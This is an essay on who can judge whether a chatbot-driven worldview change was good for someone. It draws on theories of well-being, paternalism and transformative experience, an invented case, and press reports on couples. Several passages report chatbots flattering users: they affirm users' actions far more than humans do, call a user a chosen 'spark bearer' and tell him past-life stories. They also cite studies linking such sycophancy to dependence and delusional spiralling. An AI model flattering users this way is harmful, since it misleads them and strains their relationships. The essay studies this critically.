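# When an AI changes someone's worldview and the results are mixed: who judges whether it was good for them

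## The question and the people who could answer it

Some people change their beliefs about God, morality, themselves or the world after talking with an AI chatbot for weeks or months. This is a worldview change if the new beliefs last and the person uses them to interpret much of the rest of life. The outcome can be mixed, with some parts of the person's life improving while others get worse, or with the person better off and someone close to them worse off. Users, relatives and doctors may then disagree about whether the change was good and whether anybody should act on the answer.

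Ruth, an invented example, is forty-four, belongs to a small Baptist church and drinks most evenings. She starts asking a chatbot about guilt. Eight months later she no longer believes in a God who keeps a record of sins. She now believes that all living things share a single consciousness, and that most of the guilt she carried was never hers. She is calmer and drinks perhaps twice a week. She has also left the church and rarely sees her sister Anne, who still worships there and used to have lunch with her every Sunday.

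### Four questions

People who argue about whether this was good for Ruth are often arguing about different things. Anne may mean only that the new belief is false. That is a question about God and consciousness, and there is no agreed test for answering it. Ruth's drinking has no bearing on it, since a belief can improve or ruin someone's evenings whether or not it is true. Anne thinks Ruth was right before, and an atheist colleague thinks she has traded one error for another, but neither could settle the matter by watching her.

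When Ruth calls the change good, she probably means that she is better off. Philosophers call this well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines as how well a life is going for the person living it. It differs from moral goodness. Giving money away may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but it may not be good for the giver. Whether the change was good for Ruth can also depend on the period considered, since she could be doing well in month eight and badly in year five. Some philosophers also think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total well-being.

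Another question is whether the change harmed other people. Anne has lost her Sunday lunches whether or not Ruth gained anything. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that only preventing harm to others justifies using power over an adult against their will. In a later chapter, he distinguishes a person who breaks a definite obligation, such as a parent who can no longer support their children, from one who causes grief. He thought someone whose habits pain their family may deserve reproach for unkindness, even if the habits are not vices. By that standard, Anne could fairly blame Ruth for dropping her without a word, but not for believing in a universal consciousness.

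Whether anyone may interfere is a separate question. Mill thought that a person's own good gives others a reason to argue with them, persuade them or plead with them, but no right to compel them. On his view, Anne may reason with Ruth as much as she likes, but she may not lock away the laptop. Many philosophers would allow Anne to do more. Even so, showing that Ruth is worse off would not by itself show that Anne may interfere. Someone can hold a demanding view of what makes a life good and still forbid all interference with people who fall short of it.

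### Who could judge

Ruth as she is now, the later self, has the most obvious claim to judge. Mill wrote that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances, and that nobody has more at stake. Ruth knows what an evening without wine feels like, and whether her calm is peace or numbness. She is less able to notice how she comes across to others, or how far the conversations changed the standards by which she now rates her life. Her approval of the change, given at a stated time, is an endorsement. She also has a motive to give it, because after leaving her church and hurting her sister, she would find it very hard to conclude that it was all a mistake.

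The earlier self is Ruth as she was the previous autumn, and nobody can interview her any more. The surviving evidence of her views is indirect, consisting of messages, the first weeks of the chat log, things she told Anne, and perhaps a diary. She knew what the church gave her as only a believer could, but she had not experienced the outlook that replaced it. She had an interest in keeping the values she held then, which may conflict with the values the later Ruth would use to judge.

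Anne can observe Ruth's conduct and compare it with forty years of memory. She notices who telephones whom, how much wine is in the house, and whether Ruth is gentler or shorter with people than she used to be. Researchers call someone in her position an informant, meaning a person who knows another well and reports on how they have changed. Mill called other people's interest in an adult's well-being trifling beside the adult's own, but he made an exception for "strong personal attachment", which Anne has. He also warned about people who count any conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. Anne misses her sister and thinks her sister's new religion is wrong, and her account of how Ruth is doing will partly reflect both.

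A clinician who saw Ruth for an hour could ask about sleep, mood and alcohol, follow how she reasons and, unlike either sister, compare her with many other patients. They could assess whether she can make a given decision and whether a belief is a symptom of an illness, but medical training gives them no special authority on whether consciousness is one or many. Their interest is partly professional, since a doctor who misses an illness may be held responsible. Doctors have also confused disagreement with incapacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry, they once often assumed that a patient who rejected a beneficial treatment was unfit to decide, and overrode the refusal.

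The developer is the company that trained the chatbot and sets how it behaves. Depending on what it stores and what its privacy rules permit, it may be able to read the conversations and compare them with those of many other users. It cannot see the empty chair at Sunday lunch. It earns money when people keep using the product and loses money and reputation when the product hurts them, so its interests can conflict. Unlike everyone else on the list, the developer influenced what would happen to Ruth before she typed a word, by deciding how readily the model agrees with people.

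### Three accounts of being better off

Even if all these judges agreed on the facts, they could disagree about Ruth's well-being, because they might hold different theories of what well-being is.

Hedonists say that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version of the theory, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that measure Ruth has probably gained, because she is calm on most evenings and has fewer hangovers, though she feels some loneliness on Sundays. On this view, whether her new belief is true matters only if it affects how she feels.

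Many people find that hard to accept, and Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual way to show why. The machine would give someone whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life, and they would never know they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things and to be a certain way, not just to feel as if they do and are. If he is right, and if there is no universal consciousness, Ruth's peace lacks something that a hedonist can't count. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue things other than pleasure, so a strong attachment to reality may be useful to them, and the intuition against the machine may reflect that usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being treats the dispute as open and criticises those who dismiss hedonism after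 a quick run through the thought experiment.

On a desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that they get what they want. This explains what the machine fails to provide, since somebody who wants to write a novel doesn't get their wish by hallucinating one. But the theory has to specify which desires count. If only present desires matter, Ruth is doing well, because she wants quiet and has it, and she doesn't want to go to church. But present desires can be terrible guides. In the standard example, a furious adolescent who has been forbidden to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head to punish his mother. So most desire theorists look at the whole life, and some give priority to desires about its overall shape. If Ruth spent twenty years hoping to grow old in that congregation with Anne beside her, the change may count as a loss, depending on how much weight the theory gives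 to desires she has since given up.

Other desire theorists ask what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts, leaving questions of value aside. Consider an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, and one of them might suit him better. Ruth's old contentment may have been of this kind if she had never known anything but the church. Her new contentment has a similar weakness if her knowledge of life outside comes mainly from one chatbot. With full information, she might return to the congregation or move further away from it. Not everyone accepts this test. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers still disagree about whether that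 would be the best life for her.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people in a way that does not reduce to enjoying them or wanting them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries. Ruth's friendship with Anne has shrunk, which counts against the change. If health is on the list, her lighter drinking counts in its favour, and if living by her own reflection is on it, leaving a church she had never really chosen might too. The entry for knowledge depends on whether her new belief is true, so here the question about truth feeds straight into the question about well-being. (It can enter a desire theory as well, if Ruth wants to understand the universe and not merely to feel that she does.)

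Critics call such lists élitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which a good counts only if the person also enjoys or desires it. If Ruth no longer wants or enjoys the lunches, a hybrid theorist might not count losing them as bad for her, though Anne could still report a loss of her own.

### Influence and interference

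Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Ruth and Anne could both accept that definition and still disagree about whether the preaching or the chatbot was the distorting force.

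The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* (2002) defines an act as paternalistic if it limits a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. Suppose Anne guesses Ruth's password and deletes Ruth's account. She is acting paternalistically if she does it purely for Ruth's sake. If she also wants her own Sundays free, the definition fits less well, which is a problem because relatives tend to have both motives.

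Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides one that is informed and voluntary. In *On Liberty*, Mill gives an example of the soft kind. A man is about to walk on to an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, so an onlooker may seize him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for Feinberg, the larger and more permanent the harm a choice risks, the more voluntary it must be to be protected from interference. Pressure, factual mistakes, bad reasoning and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. An interference does not count as soft just because the person will probably be grateful later, since what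 matters is the quality of the choice now. Arneson thinks the case against hard paternalism fails, because a slight interference can secure an enormous good for the person.

Some people would interfere to correct a mistake about facts but never a mistake about values. They would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believed he would float, but not if he was jumping because he thought spontaneity was important. A worldview is hard to sort this way. Ruth's belief, for example, is partly a claim about how the universe works and partly a view of what deserves her time.

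Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Others must presume that an adult has capacity, and the Act's official notes confirm that someone with capacity has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself establish that someone lacks capacity, and a person may be able to make one decision but not another. Clinicians also have to distinguish a Christian Scientist who rejects a doctor's opinion because of a doctrine about prayer from a patient who rejects it after losing touch with reality. If someone does lack capacity, whoever decides for them must consider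 their past and present wishes and, if practicable, consult those who care for them. The views of the earlier self and the family therefore count in law, but the Act sets no order of priority between past and present wishes.

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have known without it and changes their core values or preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably teaches them something but leaves those values and preferences unchanged. Religious conversion is a common example of an experience that does both. The change need not be sudden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry includes love that grows over decades, where no single meeting transforms anyone. Ruth's eight months of evenings could have changed her in the same gradual way.

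Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In their three experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships, though a single exchange is much shorter than eight months of talk about God. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model and simulations, not human subjects, to study longer conversations. They concluded that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideal reasoner, one who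 revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, into dangerous confidence in an outlandish idea. Simulations can't show how often this happens to real users, but they give a reason to read the chat log before relying on Ruth's endorsement, because careful thinking would not have been enough to protect her.

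## The Tanners: a husband who says he is better and a wife who disagrees

Travis Tanner, a car mechanic who lives outside Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, first used ChatGPT at work to troubleshoot and to communicate with Spanish-speaking colleagues. He had never really been religious, but one night in late April 2025 he had been thinking about religion and brought it up with the chatbot. He told CNN, which reported on him and his wife Kay that July, that ChatGPT "started talking differently than it normally did" and that the conversation led him to God. Around the time of the conversation, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days as too sycophantic.

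ChatGPT also called him a "spark bearer" who was "ready to guide", and he came to believe that his mission was to awaken other people. In CNN's broadcast version, the text of which appears in East Idaho News' *Idaho man says ChatGPT sparked a 'spiritual awakening'*, Travis describes the awakening as looking inward and realising that everybody bears a spark of the Creator. ChatGPT generated the name Lumina for itself, and Travis adopted it. He gave the chatbot a female voice and began speaking with it aloud.

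Travis says he is a better person for it, no longer angry all the time, more at peace, and more patient with his children. He agreed with CNN's reporter, Pamela Brown, that his life had completely changed. In July the change was about three months old, too recent for anyone to know whether it would last, but he was already using his new beliefs to decide what his life was for.

Kay gives a different account of the same months. She and Travis used to put the children to bed together, and now she has trouble getting his attention away from the chatbot. She says it flatters him and tells him "fairy tales", including that the two of them were together 11 times in a previous life. When she called it ChatGPT, he got angry and insisted that it was a being. He told her that she needed awakening too, and that it would happen. Her great fear is that the program will advise him to leave her because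 she doesn't believe in any of this. The couple, married for 14 years, would talk to Brown together about anything except the chatbot, so Brown interviewed them separately.

Travis does not think the awakening is safe for everyone. He talked to CNN partly to warn that people who aren't "grounded" could have a mental break or lose touch with reality. He wasn't worried about himself, and he said he knew ChatGPT was not sentient. "If believing in God is losing touch with reality," he added, then a lot of people have lost touch with it.

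There seems to be no later report on the couple, so it isn't publicly known whether they are still married or whether Travis still talks to Lumina.

### Who can judge which claim

Travis is the best judge of whether he feels more at peace. His anger is harder to judge, because it is partly a feeling and partly behavior that affects the people around him. He knows when he is furious and keeps it to himself, but Kay and the children can say how often he shouts.

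They are also better placed than he is to say whether he has become a more patient father. Kay's complaint about bedtimes need not contradict his claim, since a man can be gentler with his children than he used to be and also spend less of the evening with them. Travis is describing how he behaves when he is attentive, while Kay's complaint is about how often that happens. If both are right, the outcome is mixed, and the couple could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the family has gained.

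Anyone who can read the chat can check what ChatGPT wrote. Kay gave CNN screenshots, so we don't have to rely on her account to know that the replies presented the name Lumina as the chatbot's own choice, something Travis had enabled it to want. But she chose the screenshots, and the full log would show how typical they were and what Travis typed just before the replies changed. Kay also calls the flattery "love bombing", which means showing someone affection to gain control over them. Readers could find the affection in the log, but they couldn't tell from it whether ChatGPT was trying to control Travis, or whether a chatbot can have motives at all.

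She fears that ChatGPT will recommend a divorce, though neither version of CNN's report describes it doing so. Her fear is plausible, since a program that agrees with Travis about most things might well agree with him after a quarrel, but nobody could have confirmed or refuted her prediction in July 2025.

Kay and Travis seem to disagree about what he thinks Lumina is. She remembers him insisting that it was a being and showing her a reply in which it claimed to feel, but he told a reporter that it wasn't sentient. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more careful with a journalist than he is at home. He may also believe that something can be a being without feeling anything. A joint conversation might have cleared this up, but it was the one subject they refused to discuss together.

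Travis says he knows he isn't suffering from psychosis. He can't establish this by introspection, because someone with a delusion could feel just as sure. Kay says he has no history of mental illness. Her statement deserves some weight, since she would be unlikely to volunteer it if she wanted to make him sound ill, but it only covers the years before April. A clinician could examine his present state, but neither version of the report mentions that one has.

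His remark about God is a fair answer to anyone who thinks religious belief is a sign of illness, but it doesn't answer Kay, who wasn't objecting to belief in God. Billions of people believe in God, but very few believe that something chose them as a spark bearer and reached them through ChatGPT. That rarity doesn't show that the belief is a symptom, though, because many respected religious figures have said that God called them personally.

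### Kay as witness, wife and protector

The strength of Kay's case depends on whether she is speaking as a witness to how Travis behaves, as a wife with her own interests in how this turns out, or as someone who may have to protect him if he can't look after himself.

Travis's wife can compare the last three months with 14 years of marriage, and she is there in the evenings. She also stands to lose her marriage, which could affect which evenings she remembers. Both accounts are most reliable where they don't help the person giving them, as when she said that Travis had no psychiatric history and he said that an awakening could damage someone's mind.

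The risk of bias is greater when a couple is already separating. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key role in ending their long-term relationships. Nearly all were in the middle of a divorce, and many were fighting over custody. One man told her that he and his wife had almost split up in 2023, made up, and then had two very good years before his wife started analysing the marriage with ChatGPT. The marriage then collapsed in about four weeks. His wife might not have described those two years as very good. Harrison Dupré allows that some of the relationships may have been bad and the chatbot's advice sound. She also read chat logs and court records, which are good evidence of what a chatbot generated but much weaker evidence of what a marriage was like before the chatbot was used.

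As a wife and mother, Kay has complaints that don't depend on whether Travis is well. Mill distinguishes breaking a definite obligation from merely causing grief. Both parents are obliged to put the children to bed, so if Travis leaves it to her, Kay can object even if he has never been happier. She isn't being paternalistic when she asks him to put the phone down at eight o'clock, because she is asking for her own sake and the children's, but she has no such claim on him just because she finds Lumina ridiculous.

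Kay had done very little as a protector, someone who acts for the other person's good. She was trying to keep the chatbot away from the children, but that is ordinary parental authority and didn't restrict her husband's beliefs. Some relatives go further and ask a court for power over an adult. Kay said she didn't know where to go from here, except to love and support him and hope that "we don't need a straitjacket later".

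The roles are easy to confuse because the same sentence can fit all of them. If Kay says that she is losing her husband, she may be reporting that he is distracted, saying that she is lonely, or asking for help on his behalf. A friend or doctor who hears this should probably ask what she has seen, what she wants for herself, and what she thinks he needs, and expect three different answers. They could also ask somebody with less at stake the same questions, which is why researchers who use informants prefer to have more than one.

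This division still treats Travis as a self-contained person, separate from both his wife and the chatbot, which relational accounts of autonomy reject. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe the self as something people keep forming through their relationships with parents, friends, partners and colleagues, and with technology too. A person's decisions grow out of these relationships, so governing oneself can't mean being free of them. Kay helped shape who Travis was when he started that conversation in April, and she isn't an outsider when she talks to him about what he values.

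Lumina isn't an outsider either, if Travis now works out his values in conversation with it. Schiller and colleagues don't think that every influence supports people's well-being equally, so a relational account needs some further test for telling a good influence from a bad one. They also observe that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own in the world and exists only in relation to its user's, which could help supply that test. They are writing about software that answers email and plans journeys, but the point seems to apply more strongly to a spiritual guide. Kay can disagree with Travis from a life of her own, which Lumina doesn't have. Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies people's relationships with technology, told CNN that ChatGPT can be more compelling than a wife or children because it is easier and "always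 says yes".

### Two couples with other outcomes

Chris Smith and a woman known as Ayrin each fell in love with a version of ChatGPT. Neither reports new beliefs about God or the universe, so these are not clear cases of worldview change. But their partners struggled, much as Kay did, to work out what was going on.

Jones (2025), in *ChatGPT*, interviewed Smith, a 35-year-old truck driver, that February. He had set up two telescopes for a Valentine's date, one for himself and one for Sol, his chatbot companion. He said that talking to Sol had made him more compassionate and had improved his relationships with his children and with Sasha Cagle, his girlfriend of five years. Smith and Cagle appeared on CBS in June, after he had proposed to Sol. The Daily Beast's *Man's Emotional Proposal to Flirty AI Chatbot Concerns Human Partner* reports that Cagle said she had known he used AI but not how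 deep it went, and had wondered whether she was doing something wrong. Smith said he would cut down if she asked, but he didn't know whether he would stop. Cagle answered that a refusal to stop would be a deal-breaker. The Daily Beast presented her as concerned, while Futurism, writing about the same interview, thought she seemed "fairly sanguine".

A year later, Smith was much happier still. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) reports that he spent Valentine's Day with Cagle and had given up his dates with Sol, though they still talked. He credited Sol's encouragement with helping him eat better, pay off debt and become a better partner. Cagle could check the debt against a bank statement. His claim to be a better partner is less secure, because the article quotes only Smith, and he had said the same thing in February 2025, when Cagle may not yet have known how attached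 he was to Sol. The couple were still together, which is some evidence in his favour.

In Ayrin's marriage, the unworried spouse lacked information. Hill (2025), in The New York Times, described how Ayrin, then 28, created an AI boyfriend called Leo. She was living with her family abroad, thousands of miles from her husband, Joe, to study nursing while the couple saved money. She told Joe about Leo in texts with laughing emojis and sent him a sample of her erotic role play with Leo. He didn't mind, and Upworthy's *Woman fell in love with an AI chatbot* quotes him calling Leo "a personalized virtual pal". But Ayrin was becoming obsessed and felt guilty about it. According to the NZ Herald, which reprinted part of Hill's article, she didn't tell Joe how much she was spending after she moved to a $200-a-month subscription.

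Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of a later New York Times article, describes how Ayrin's relationship with Leo ended. She had been spending up to 56 hours a week with Leo. In January 2025 she noticed that it had started agreeing with everything, and she lost interest, because she had valued it partly for correcting her. She was also spending more time with people from an online forum she had founded for users with AI partners. She fell for one of them, told Joe she wanted a divorce, and cancelled her subscription that June.

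Kay Tanner is afraid that a chatbot will tell her husband to leave. Nothing in the story suggests that Leo told Ayrin to leave Joe. She left him after meeting another man through the forum, and by then she had almost stopped using ChatGPT. She describes the new relationship as trickier than the one with Leo, but she sounds happy in it. The later article doesn't quote Joe, so his view of the outcome is missing too.

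All of these accounts rest on short interviews with people who were willing to talk to a reporter. Travis talked partly because he wanted to awaken and warn people. A couple who argued about a chatbot for a fortnight and then forgot about it would have no story to offer. Researchers who read online forums have a similar problem. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users disagreed about whether a chatbot was validating people or feeding delusions, and they warn that those who post there may not be typical of AI users. These couples show that a partner can be alarmed, reconciled or oblivious, but not how often each happens.

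### Akhlaghi's case against interfering

Even a partner who sees everything clearly has to decide what to do about it. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi (2022) asks when someone may try to stop another person from making a transformative choice, a choice about whether to have a transformative experience. He counts force, coercion, manipulation and even rational persuasion as interference, where rational persuasion means giving reasons and evidence.

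Often nobody can tell beforehand whether an experience will make someone worse off, which makes it hard to apply the natural rule that others may interfere when it would. Akhlaghi imagines Charlie, whose brother Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, which is good for some people and bad for others. Even if Charlie is a father himself, that doesn't help much, because holding his own baby may have filled him with joy, while Adam, with a different history and temperament, may feel fear and regret. Still, interference must sometimes be permissible. If a man wanted to go on a killing spree to find out what it was like, other people could stop him without knowing what it would be like for him.

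A person's best interests may not settle whether a change is good for them. Siavash has a well-paid job in the city and wants to become a schoolteacher. His friend Shireen worries that he won't be able to afford his expensive tastes, but he might manage to, or he might lose those tastes. Even if Shireen could foresee everything, she would still have to choose between the interests he has now and those he would have as a teacher. Akhlaghi thinks favouring either would be arbitrary.

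Decision theory has a more careful version of the same idea, in which Shireen compares the expected utility of each option. She multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and should interfere only if the transformative option has the lower total. But the value of each result depends partly on what teaching would be like for Siavash, which he can find out only by teaching, and on whether he rates the result by his present values or his later ones.

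Akhlaghi then adds the premise that a person acts permissibly only if they have good reason to believe that the conditions that make the act permissible hold. If any of the three answers were true, he says, nobody could have such a reason in advance, so nobody could ever permissibly interfere with a transformative choice. The would-be killer is a counterexample, so all three answers must be false.

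The argument moves rather quickly from what people can't know to what they have no good reason to believe. Charlie can't be certain how Adam will take to fatherhood, but he has known Adam all his life and has watched many other people become parents, which could give him a decent reason for a guess. The argument works only if transformative experiences are so unpredictable that such evidence counts for almost nothing, and some are surely more predictable than that.

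Akhlaghi's own answer is that people have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to find out, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-making. People who choose to find out who they will become can later see themselves as partly their own work, even though they couldn't predict the result. The right belongs to the person facing the choice now, so Charlie doesn't have to work out what the future Adam would want.

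Others have a corresponding duty not to interfere, but strong enough moral reasons can outweigh it. The wrong of murder outweighs the killer's interest in self-discovery, and protecting a friend from gratuitous mutilation outweighs the friend's interest in self-discovery. The more a choice is likely to affect someone's core values and identity, the stronger the reasons for interfering must be. For example, keeping someone from going to university requires a much stronger justification than keeping them from eating their first cheeseburger.

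Akhlaghi argues that rational persuasion can interfere with someone's self-making even when it respects their ability to reason. An argument may come so early or so forcefully that it leaves the person no room to deliberate, or the persuader may talk as if they knew what the experience would be like for the chooser. According to the University of Cambridge's account of his work, Akhlaghi says that giving factual information can be justified if the chooser asks for it and doesn't already have it. He also doesn't want people to make these choices entirely alone, according to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he was a research fellow.

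Suppose Travis had announced in March that he would discuss God with ChatGPT every night and see who he became. If Kay had told him that it would ruin his mind, she would have been claiming to know how it would go for him. She would not have been claiming that if she had told him about people who had been harmed that way, or said that she needed him at bedtime. Akhlaghi's theory distinguishes these remarks well, though under it, all of them could still count as interference if she made them to stop him.

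### Doubts about the right, and a right not to change

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject the right. They point out that Akhlaghi gives little argument for it beyond calling it highly plausible, and they argue that it handles the problem of ignorance no better than the answers he rejected. The mutilation case may illustrate this, because to say that the harm outweighs the friend's right, Akhlaghi has to judge that cutting off half one's body is a harm without hearing from the person the friend would become.

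Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald also argue that the right covers both too much and too little. It can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and the most plausible version of it would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. In the killer's case, it seems more natural to say that he never had a right to discover himself through murder than to say that he had one, but other people's lives outweighed it. But they keep what they regard as Akhlaghi's real insight, that people are justified in interfering with transformative choices, even by argument, much less often than they suppose. So a spouse who doubts that this right exists still has a reason to hesitate before interfering.

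Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, is inclined to accept the right and asks about the opposite case, in which someone presses another person to go through a transformation. In one of his examples, a woman gets a job in a very different culture and asks her husband to come with her. The more the move would change him, the less appropriate it is for her to expect him to come, even if she never demands it. Silver concludes that people have a right to affirm who they have been by declining a transformative choice.

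Silver also bases this right on self-authorship. Akhlaghi treats self-authorship as valuable, while Silver thinks people's values can count as their own only if they have helped shape themselves over time. The right therefore doesn't depend on how good the person's life is, or on whether the change would be bad for them. Parents who make their seventeen-year-old son skip his last year of school to go to university may wrong him even if he ends up happier. People can lose the right by routinely wronging others, as a bully does.

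In the Tanners' marriage, this right most obviously protects Kay. Travis told her she needed awakening and that it would come. Even if it would make her calmer, as he says it made him, she is entitled to stay as she is, and he shouldn't treat her refusal as a failing.

### A change that Travis never chose

It is less clear how either right applies to Travis. Akhlaghi's covers only voluntary transformative experiences. In a footnote, he sets aside involuntary ones, which are unintended consequences of something the person did, and nonvoluntary ones, which result from actions the person didn't cause, such as a parents' divorce that their child has to live with. Travis chose to talk about religion one night in April. By his own account, the chatbot then began responding in a new way, and the awakening followed. Akhlaghi's right covers a man who enters a monastery to find out who he will become,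 but Travis had chosen only to have a conversation.

Extending the right to cover that night wouldn't work either, because the right exists to protect people who choose to learn who they will become, and Travis had made no such choice. Kay also heard about Lumina only after the change had begun, when Travis showed her his phone while she was doing the dishes, so she couldn't have prevented it.

After that night, however, he did have choices. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that transform a person through a later event from choices that themselves transform the person. The April conversation, if it fits at all, is of the first kind. Taking up a mission to awaken others looks more like the second, since committing himself to it was part of becoming that sort of man. By July he knew that the conversations had changed him and believed that they could break someone's mind,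 and he continued them. Akhlaghi's right could cover his decision to continue.

There are two difficulties in applying Akhlaghi's theory to Travis. First, he may already know what talking to Lumina is like, in which case more of it would teach him nothing that he could learn only by experience. Second, his decision to continue may not be fully autonomous, because months of flattery may have shaped the values behind it. The philosopher David Enoch argues that preferences caused by injustice are less autonomous, and that this weakens the reasons against interfering with them. A sycophantic chatbot is not obviously an injustice, so someone would have to show that flattery also makes preferences less autonomous. If it does, Kay has more room to intervene than Akhlaghi's theory suggests.

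Whether Travis can use Silver's right against Kay depends on the same issue. If Kay wants him to give up the awakening, she is asking him to go through a second transformation, and he could reply that he is entitled to stay as he is. But Silver means the right to protect values that people have formed autonomously, and accepts that it gives less protection to values they haven't. Reading the chat log might help establish whether Travis argued with the replies, tested them, or took ideas from elsewhere, or simply accepted what he read.

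Kay can still tell her husband what she sees, ask him to see a doctor, and insist on help at bedtime. Even if he has a right to keep talking to Lumina, that right doesn't include leaving the children to Kay. Deleting his account in secret is harder to justify, because it would take the decision away from a man who, judging by the public evidence, could still discuss it.

Kay could also say what she is willing to live with, as Cagle did. An ultimatum puts pressure on a spouse, but that doesn't make it wrong. Silver gives the example of two people approaching each other on a footpath. If one moves firmly to the right, the other more or less has to do the same, and neither has done anything wrong. Cagle left Smith free to keep Sol and told him she might not stay if he did. Kay had not gone that far when she spoke to CNN.

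## Becoming a vampire: whether the earlier or the later self should judge

Travis Tanner says he is a better person now, judging by his current values. In March he might have used different standards and reached a different answer. In a well-known thought experiment by the American philosopher L. A. Paul, the same conflict arises before the change, while the person can still refuse it.

### A choice that no human can assess

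Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. The vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so the person can consider what would be good for them without having to weigh murder. Vampires are immortal, fast and strong, with senses that humans lack. In OUPblog's *Vampires and life decisions*, the change is permanent and involves sleeping in a coffin. The person's friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they all say it is the best thing ever. When asked what it is like, they answer that a human couldn't understand.

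Expected-utility theory requires the probability and value of each possible result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. A win would earn $105, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, and declining it is worth nothing. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire knows the probability, because the bite always works, but not the value. Paul thinks people usually find the value of an outcome by imagining themselves in it. A human can't do that for a vampire's life, so its utility is undefined and the expected utility of becoming a vampire can't be calculated.

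More careful thought wouldn't help someone decide whether to become a vampire. Paul compares the choice to a breakfast menu in Thailand that offers pineapple and durian, a fruit whose taste people have likened to "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer". Chefs disagree about durian, and a traveller who has never tried it can't know whether they would prefer it to pineapple. The stakes are low, so they can toss a coin. The would-be vampire can't know what they would prefer either, but their choice is permanent.

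Paul imagines a happily child-free person who sees being child-free as part of who they are, and supposes that all the evidence shows such people value parenthood enormously once they have a child. If this person simply maximises utility, they should have one. But they would value parenthood highly only after becoming a parent, and they value it little now. Following the evidence would mean replacing their present self with another, which Paul calls a kind of self-alienation.

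By the time anyone asks whether Ruth's change was good for her, she has lived with both her old outlook and her new one. Mill thought that people who had experienced two pleasures were the right judges of which was better. But Ruth may remember the old outlook badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of adults who marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus and can no longer take up that point of view. Ruth might remember the guilt vividly and barely recall how it felt to be forgiven. Even with a perfect memory, she would have to decide which values to judge by.

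### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own answer is that a person can choose for the sake of discovery. Someone who wants to learn what a vampire's life is like, whether it turns out well or badly, can rationally accept the bite, and someone who doesn't care to know can rationally refuse. (Akhlaghi's right to revelatory autonomy protects choices of this kind.)

Paul's appeal to the value of discovery has won little support, according to Villiger's review of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024). Paul holds that the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh everything a person knows about it in advance. If so, it should also be able to outweigh the value of discovery, since learning what vampires feel would hardly make up for several centuries of misery. A wish for discovery also doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options, such as joining a convent and joining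 the army. Nor does discovery help in judging the result, because Ruth would have discovered something whether the change was good or terrible for her.

Other critics think the gap is smaller than Paul believes. Amy Kind argues that imagination works by degrees, so someone who has babysat can imagine parenthood by scaling up that experience. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which miss details that are obvious once somebody mentions them. Few people have considered, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Paul can reply that anyone who already knows enough about an experience won't be transformed by it. That reply is consistent, but it means her argument covers fewer real cases. The critics' case is weakest for new senses, since nothing in a deaf person's life seems to resemble hearing.

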